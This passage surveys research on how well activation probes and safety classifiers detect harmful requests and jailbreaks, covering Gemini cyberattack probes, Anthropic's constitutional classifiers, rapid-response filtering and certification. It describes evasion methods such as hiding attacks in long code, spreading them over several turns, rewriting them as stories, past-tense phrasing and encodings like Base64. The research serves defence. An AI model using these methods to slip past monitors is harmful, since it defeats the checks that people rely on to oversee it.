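Llama's activations contain enough information to identify the dataset an input came from, since a simple classifier trained on them did so 89% of the time. To test whether the probes relied on this information, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in a Llama probe, 14 lost more than half their weight, or changed sign, when some dataset was left out of training.

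But removing those 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The signals for source and harm therefore seem to overlap, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried, such as giving small datasets more weight, raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

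In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes respond to cues other than harm. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and it correctly classified at least 98% of new examples from the same two sources. They then had a language model replace the harmful terms in the harmful requests with innocent ones while keeping the grammar. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these now harmless requests. When the team had these requests rephrased, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of the harmful dataset. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain words such as "kill".

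These probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in unfamiliar collections. That is much worse than in Fomin's study, probably because each probe's harmful examples came from a single source. Adversarial training taught a similar cue to one of the models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested, since that model refused harmless requests phrased as commands.

The guarded models contained information about whether requests were harmful that the probes did not extract. When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether the same unfamiliar requests were harmful, the models were right on at least 96% of them. The requests came from well-known public collections, which may have made the task easier. Asking is less reliable for other kinds of harm. When Fomin asked Llama to detect prompt injections, it caught between 11% and 93% of them, depending on the wording of the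 question. The wording that caught the most also flagged 19% of harmless texts.

David and Fomin combined the two approaches. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and took the probe's activations from the end of that instruction. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this raised the average share of malicious inputs caught on datasets left out of training from 31% to 51% for Llama, but only from 30% to 35% for a Qwen model. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised Llama's AUC almost as much, but lowered the share caught at the 1% false-alarm rate. The probe's training data was the same in every case, so at least part of the weakness came from where the probe read its activations.

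### Typing errors

Typing errors are a common difference between test sets and real messages. David and colleagues simulated them by changing about three characters per message, mostly near the end, by swapping neighboring keys or altering punctuation and capitals. The probe's AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at the strict threshold the share of harm it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

A typing error strongly changes the activations at its own position, but the effect fades within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the last token of the message is therefore vulnerable to errors just before it. When the team added a short fixed text after the message and read the activations there, the loss shrank from 12 points to 0.6. Training the probe on messages with typing errors left a loss of 3.7 points.

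Averaging over all the tokens also solved the problem. A probe that passes each token's activations through a small network before averaging lost 0.3 points. But when every second word contained an error, the same probe lost 17 points, while the original lost 7. A repair can thus make a probe robust to one pattern of errors but more vulnerable to another, as happened with different perturbations of images.

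### Long prompts and long conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly with short prompts, and tested them on several kinds of input that a deployed model receives. Some test prompts contained an attack request before, after or within a huge amount of ordinary code, and could be about a million tokens long.

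A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of these long ones. A small example shows why. Suppose each token of an attack request scores 5, each token of harmless code scores −1, and the probe flags averages above 0. A request of 100 tokens has an average of 5. Adding 900 tokens of code after it lowers the average to (500 − 900) / 1,000 = −0.4, so the probe doesn't flag the request.

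Taking the highest token score instead would catch it, but a long harmless prompt offers many chances for one token to score high by accident. The design that the team selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

score = max over t of (α₍t−9₎v₍t−9₎ + … + αₜvₜ) / (α₍t−9₎ + … + αₜ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is its learned weight. The full probe uses ten such sets of scores and weights. In the example, a window inside the request still averages 5, no matter how much code follows.

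The table compares the main designs. An attention probe uses the same kind of learned weights but averages over the whole prompt. The last column covers short attacks that another model rewrote as part of a story.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
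| Attention probe | 88% | 0.0% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 0% | 44% | 3% | 4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 1.2% | 29% | 36% |
| Highest window average (selected) | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

A better probe design and better training data each solved the problem of length. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because the prompts' activations don't fit in the processors' memory. Length can also defeat a text filter. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model prompted to act as a filter, missed 55% of the long attacks.

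The selected probe missed about a quarter of conversations in which a harmful aim emerges over several turns, even though the training data included some. The version that uses the highest token scores missed only 3% of them, but it flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe also missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

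The team chose each threshold using a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They set the thresholds on short prompts, so these too may not suit longer ones. They also tried sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or the model alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google has since put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products.

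### Which added examples help

Training on long prompts worked, but training on multi-turn conversations left many attacks undetected. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) examines when additional examples help. Language models wrote up to 590 training conversations for each of three probes. One probe detected high-stakes situations, one detected replies that could harm a person, and one judged whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Each probe had to work on four to six kinds of conversation, such as medical dialogues or disputes over a document.

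A probe trained only on the kind used in the test made half of its eventual improvement within about 7 to 11 examples, whichever of the three things it detected. The three differed in how much training on the other kinds helped.

| What the probe detects | AUC on kinds absent from training | Share of the gain left without examples of the tested kind |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 95% |
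| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 90% |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | about 67% |

The first column comes from probes trained on one kind and tested on the others. With real conversations instead of generated ones, the values were lower (0.87, 0.75 and 0.59) but in the same order.

Checkervarty turns this into a rough rule for planning. If there are K kinds and T is the AUC on kinds absent from training, then a mixed training set needs about

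R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set made only of the tested kind. When T is 1, the kinds can replace one another and R is 1. When T is 0.5, they don't help one another at all and R is K. For instructions, with K = 6 and T = 0.80, the rule gives 3, while the measured figure was about 5. It came within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test collections with real data and 8 of 13 with generated data.

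Adding more generated conversations of the tested kind stopped improving the probes at an AUC between 0.84 and 0.96, while probes trained on real conversations reached at least 0.99. Basing the generation prompts on samples of the real conversations raised the plateau by up to 0.23. The gap between generated and real data may help explain the Gemini result, since that team's multi-turn conversations were also synthetic. A developer who adds the right kind of example can still fall short if the examples don't resemble what users write.

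The study covers only three tasks and mostly one probe design, and it measures AUC, which can hide failures at a strict threshold. Its main result still fits the drop Fomin saw when AdvBench and HarmBench were both missing. Either dataset had made up for the absence of the other, so a third set of similar requests would probably have added little.

### Comparison with the image results

Leaving out a dataset serves much the same purpose as measuring effective robustness, but the calculation is cruder. It subtracts the score on unfamiliar data from the score on familiar data instead of using a fitted line, so a mediocre classifier can have a small gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested text filters, and the filter whose accuracy fell least on new prompts classified only 56% of the public prompts correctly.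 However, there were only 145 new prompts, all written by Young and nearly all attacks.

Fomin's four probes avoid this problem because their AUCs on familiar data differ by at most 0.003. On left-out sources, they differ by up to 0.09. A probe's score on familiar data therefore predicted very little about its score on new data, unlike the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers. However, four models are too few to fit a line, and their familiar scores had almost no room to vary. Leaving out a dataset also changes the training data, whereas the image tests changed only the test data.

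Probes fail on unfamiliar inputs partly for the same reason image classifiers do. Many cues separate harmful from harmless texts in a limited collection, and a probe can learn one, such as a style of phrasing, that fails on other texts. Networks trained on tinted images or on masks of one color made the same kind of mistake. But the probes made it after ordinary training, without any search for worst cases, so the similarity is to shortcut learning in general and doesn't extend to how an Lp budget affects which features a classifier learns.

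The failures on long prompts and typing errors resemble the image failures more in outcome than in cause. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks missed none after the team changed only how it combined its token scores. It had already learned to recognize the attacks, but averaging the scores had hidden them. Gathering more varied training data is a laborious way to fix such a fault, so it makes sense to check first how a probe combines its scores.

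A weak probe also does a different kind of damage from a badly chosen Lp defense. Because the probe leaves the guarded model unchanged, its failures on harmless inputs are false alarms, which can be frequent. Fomin's Llama probe flagged 17% of the Enron emails as malicious when they were left out of its training data.

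## When a narrow threat model is worth defending

Nobody can train or test a safeguard on every possible input, so every developer has to specify a set of inputs. Researchers disagree about how to choose that set and how much a developer can justifiably claim from a good result on it.

### A realistic attacker

Gilmer and colleagues argue that security research should start from what a real attacker would do. In 2018 they surveyed more than fifty papers on defenses against restricted image changes. Nearly all used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within an Lp ball. The team looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found none. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream a boxing match get past copyright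 detectors by cropping the video or filming a television screen, which their viewers notice but don't mind.

Every classifier gets some ordinary images wrong, so an attacker may not need to alter an image and can instead keep submitting ordinary ones until one is mislabeled. This works better against a defense that lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as Lp training usually does. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defense then available for small images of handwritten digits, using changes far outside the Lp ball it was designed for. Drawing a line across the digit in a random direction fooled it after a median of six tries.

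Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, differed from the others on how to weigh this loss of accuracy. He argued that developers should choose a defense for the mix of ordinary and attacked inputs they expect. Suppose that attackers supply a share p of all images. A defense that costs L points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains G points on attacked ones raises overall accuracy if

p > L / (L + G)

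The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the study by Taori and colleagues lost 13.7 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and gained about 39 under attack. By this rule, it is the better choice only if more than 26% of the images come from attackers who keep to small pixel changes. In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a different defense breaks even at 7.1%. The rule counts all errors equally, so a defense against a rare but disastrous error could be worthwhile at a much lower share of attacks.

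Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, make a milder request, for more research on attacks that people can see and attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. They grant that simplified problems help drive progress, and warn only against concentrating too heavily on any one. They also suggest more realistic limits on the attacker. For instance, if a company keeps its model private, an attacker may get only a limited number of tries, and a defense that withstands that many may be good enough.

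### Measurable objectives

The best argument for narrow tests is that a vague goal makes failure hard to see. Leo Schwinn and colleagues make this case in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Attackers have defeated more than 50 published defenses by adapting to them, even though image researchers had exact rules and known labels. Tests of language models depend on more choices, including the requests, the attack and the judge, so it is harder to tell why a score changed. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A high failure rate on such requests may reflect a design choice rather than a weak defense.

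Schwinn and colleagues propose splitting the problem into parts that researchers can measure. In one test, researchers could try to elicit only slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. In another, they would train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. They would then know that a successful prompt exists, so an attack that failed to get the key must have been too weak. In an ordinary jailbreak test, a failed attack could mean either that the attack was weak or that the safeguard was strong.

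They offer such tests as a complement to research on real systems, and they raise the objections themselves. Classifiers with good Lp scores failed against simple color changes. People, not automated searches, discovered that putting a request in the past tense bypassed many models' refusals. Real attackers also have to get past filters and account monitoring, which a test of a single model leaves out.

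The history of Lp research supports both sides. Gilmer and colleagues take the large number of papers as a sign that clear rules encourage follow-up work. But Goodfellow and his coauthors introduced the Lp ball as a toy problem, hoping its solutions would carry over to other problems, and by 2018 it seemed they had not. Clear rules also didn't ensure reliable scores, because finding the worst image in a ball is NP-hard, so no known method can always do it in a reasonable time. The test with a secret key has an advantage here because its designers know an answer before the search begins.

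### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Gilmer and colleagues want to know whether a defense would stop someone from attacking a real system, while Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to be able to tell whether their methods are improving. A company that deploys a classifier must also know how reliable it is when nobody is attacking, which requires tests on natural shifts. Lp scores are a poor guide to such shifts, but Taori and colleagues stress that this is no reason to stop research on attacks.

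The conflict is over what evidence should support a new defense. Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage attacks that lack open-source code or are not part of an established test framework. Gilmer and colleagues want threat models based on attacks against real systems, and such attacks are rarely standard when they first appear. The past-tense attack, for example, was not part of any established framework in 2024. It seems sensible to compare methods using standard attacks, but to allow any attack within the threat model when a developer claims that a product is secure.

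### One kind of harm, many kinds of attack

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) assumes a non-expert attacker who needs detailed answers to many questions and can't check whether they are correct. The team therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field.

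They illustrate the reasoning with a ten-step process. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Assuming independence favors the defender, because a jailbreak that works for one question often works for the next. The attacker can also try again.

The constitution in the name is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It is separate from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. A language model writes requests and answers for each item on the list. The team then translates and rewords these and applies known kinds of jailbreak to them. The team trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as it is written and can stop it partway.

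This specified set covers many forms of request on a narrow subject, whereas Lp training covers pictures of any subject but allows only one kind of change to them.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people, an estimated 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got it to answer all ten set questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found such a strategy, though nine of the 113 submitted reports described getting answers to more than six questions.

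But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it useless as a product. The team then built a cheaper, less strict version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data. With the classifiers, the model blocked more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

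This is strong evidence that a defense against one kind of harm can work against unfamiliar kinds of attack. However, the usable version was tested only against attacks prepared in advance, while the people who could adapt their attacks had tested a version that was too strict to use. Sharma and colleagues also found that false refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so the 0.38 points understate the increase for chemists.

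### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the earlier design. Some attacks scattered a request over a longer text, and others disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Such attacks also make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, the final version screens all traffic with an activation probe and sends only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Paid testers attacked each version, trying to get answers to eight questions. The team counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half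 the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with probe (final) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

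The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, we would expect 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk attacks, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier rate. That difference is harder to explain by chance, though the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

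Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They had also found none for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the bounty program found some for it with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on who is searching and with what tools.

A developer can also choose too narrow a subject. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons questions was enough. Models had become better at real scientific work, and Anthropic was now concerned about well-resourced attackers, so it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer most biology and chemistry requests. The original threat model had assumed an attacker without expertise, so even a perfect score against it would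 not have shown whether the new model was safe to release.

### Repair after discovery

Developers can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to block each kind soon after it appears. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. They took one successful example of each kind, had another language model write many similar ones, and retrained an input filter on them.

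When the same kinds of jailbreak carried new harmful requests, their success rate fell by 99.6%. For altered versions, such as one using a code the filter had not seen, it fell by 93.6%. An attack that had worked half the time would now work about 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and 3.2% of the time in an altered one.

The altered versions still closely resemble known attacks, so the 15-fold reduction doesn't show how well the filter would work against an entirely new kind of attack. The filter refused hardly any more harmless requests than before, but the team took the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection, which they acknowledge probably helped.

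Narrow training is appropriate here because the developer knows which attack to stop. But someone must notice the attack first, and Peng and colleagues assume developers can recognize a successful jailbreak after the model has replied. Responding after the fact suits harms that build up over many uses, such as fraud, but offers little protection if a single answer could cause a disaster. Anthropic combines both approaches for Fable 5. The company expects some universal jailbreaks to remain, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

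Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, automated the step of noticing new attacks. They first confirmed the problem with Meta's Llama Guard, which caught 72% of plain harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% after three kinds of jailbreak had altered them. Their own filter, a small model based on GPT-2, measures how far a prompt's internal features f(x) lie from the average features μ of its training prompts:

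d = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Σ describes how much the features normally vary, so a given difference counts for more in a feature that is usually steady. The filter computes this distance from the prompt to the safe training prompts and again to the harmful ones. If both distances are large, it treats the prompt as unfamiliar, and the system uses it for further training.

The filter flagged about 95% of jailbreaks across ten kinds as unfamiliar. It then reached its best performance against a given kind after a median of two training steps, each on a single prompt. The range was 2 to 38 steps, and the filter needed notably more for Base64, a text encoding, and for translation into Zulu. On ordinary prompts, its score stayed near 85% on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms.

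However, every unfamiliar prompt that Yang and colleagues used for these updates was an attack. A harmless question in Zulu would probably look unfamiliar too, so the filter might learn to block it. To prevent this, developers could also train the filter on harmless prompts in the same form as each new attack.

### What a proof covers

Certification seems to escape the problem of clever attackers, because it proves that no change within a stated distance can alter a classifier's prediction. In randomized smoothing, a widely applicable method, a program adds random noise to an image many times and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has a probability of at least p₁, and every other label has at most p₂, then the certified L2 distance is

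r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.64. The program estimates the probabilities from samples, so the result holds with a chosen level of confidence.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why such a certificate does not yet make a system secure. It guarantees that the label will stay the same, but not that the label is correct. A classifier that labels every image a dog would get a certificate of unlimited size for each one. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, and a deployed system has no true label to check the prediction against. On labelled test images, researchers can avoid this problem by counting only correct predictions.

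The guarantee also shrinks when the attacker uses a different norm. For an image with n brightness values, an L2 certificate of size r guarantees robustness only up to an L∞ distance of r/√n. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388, so an L2 certificate of 0.64 protects against L∞ changes of less than half a brightness level out of 255. Brightening the whole photograph by 10% of the pixel range changes it by about sixty times the certified L2 distance.

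Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. They would prefer developers to present a certificate as an assurance limited to a particular threat model, distance and kind of data. A proof is probably most useful where something outside the model, such as a sensor with a known maximum error, keeps inputs within the certified set.

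### From test results to claims

A developer who makes a claim about a safeguard should name the specified set, including the harms, kinds of attack and languages it covers. The developer should report results separately for kinds of attack left out of training, because an average can hide failures like those Hu and colleagues found with their new attack, or those of probes on left-out datasets.

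Natural shifts, such as typing errors or a change of language, also need their own results because they usually aren't attacks. Measurements of how much a safeguard disrupts harmless use should include figures for the people most affected as well as the average over all traffic.

When testers find no successful attack, the claim should include how hard they looked. If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−λT). For T = 1,000 and λ = 0.003, this is 5%. A clean result after 1,000 hours is therefore compatible with one discovery every 330 hours, or about two months of full-time work by one person. This estimate also assumes that future attackers are no better than the testers.

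The wording in Anthropic's 2026 documents ranges from broad to careful. The Fable 5 announcement opens by describing a model "that we've made safe for general use". Further on, Anthropic reports that an external bug bounty on its cybersecurity classifiers found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours, but that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic also says that preventing such jailbreaks completely is likely impossible.

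In the later system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" and acknowledged that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. To interpret the claim about jailbreaks, a reader needs to know what counts as critical and how much testing supports it.

### Rewording one claim

The phrase "safe for general use" covers every harm, every attacker and every user, which no test could support. The results in the same announcement do support a narrower claim:

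In more than 1,000 hours of paid outside testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, though a government institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Across all subjects, the safeguards send fewer than 5% of sessions, some of them harmless, to a less capable model.

This version specifies the harm, the kind of attack, the effort and the cost, but it doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of attack. Anthropic reports that in an outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests, whether they were sent alone or with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But developers can train on public techniques, so this result could support a claim about new kinds of attack only if Anthropic showed that it had left some of the 30 out of training.

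The claim should also include how often the safeguards trigger for people who ask harmless questions on the guarded subjects. Security staff probably trigger them in far more than 5% of their sessions. The share must be high for biologists by design, since most biology requests go to the weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.
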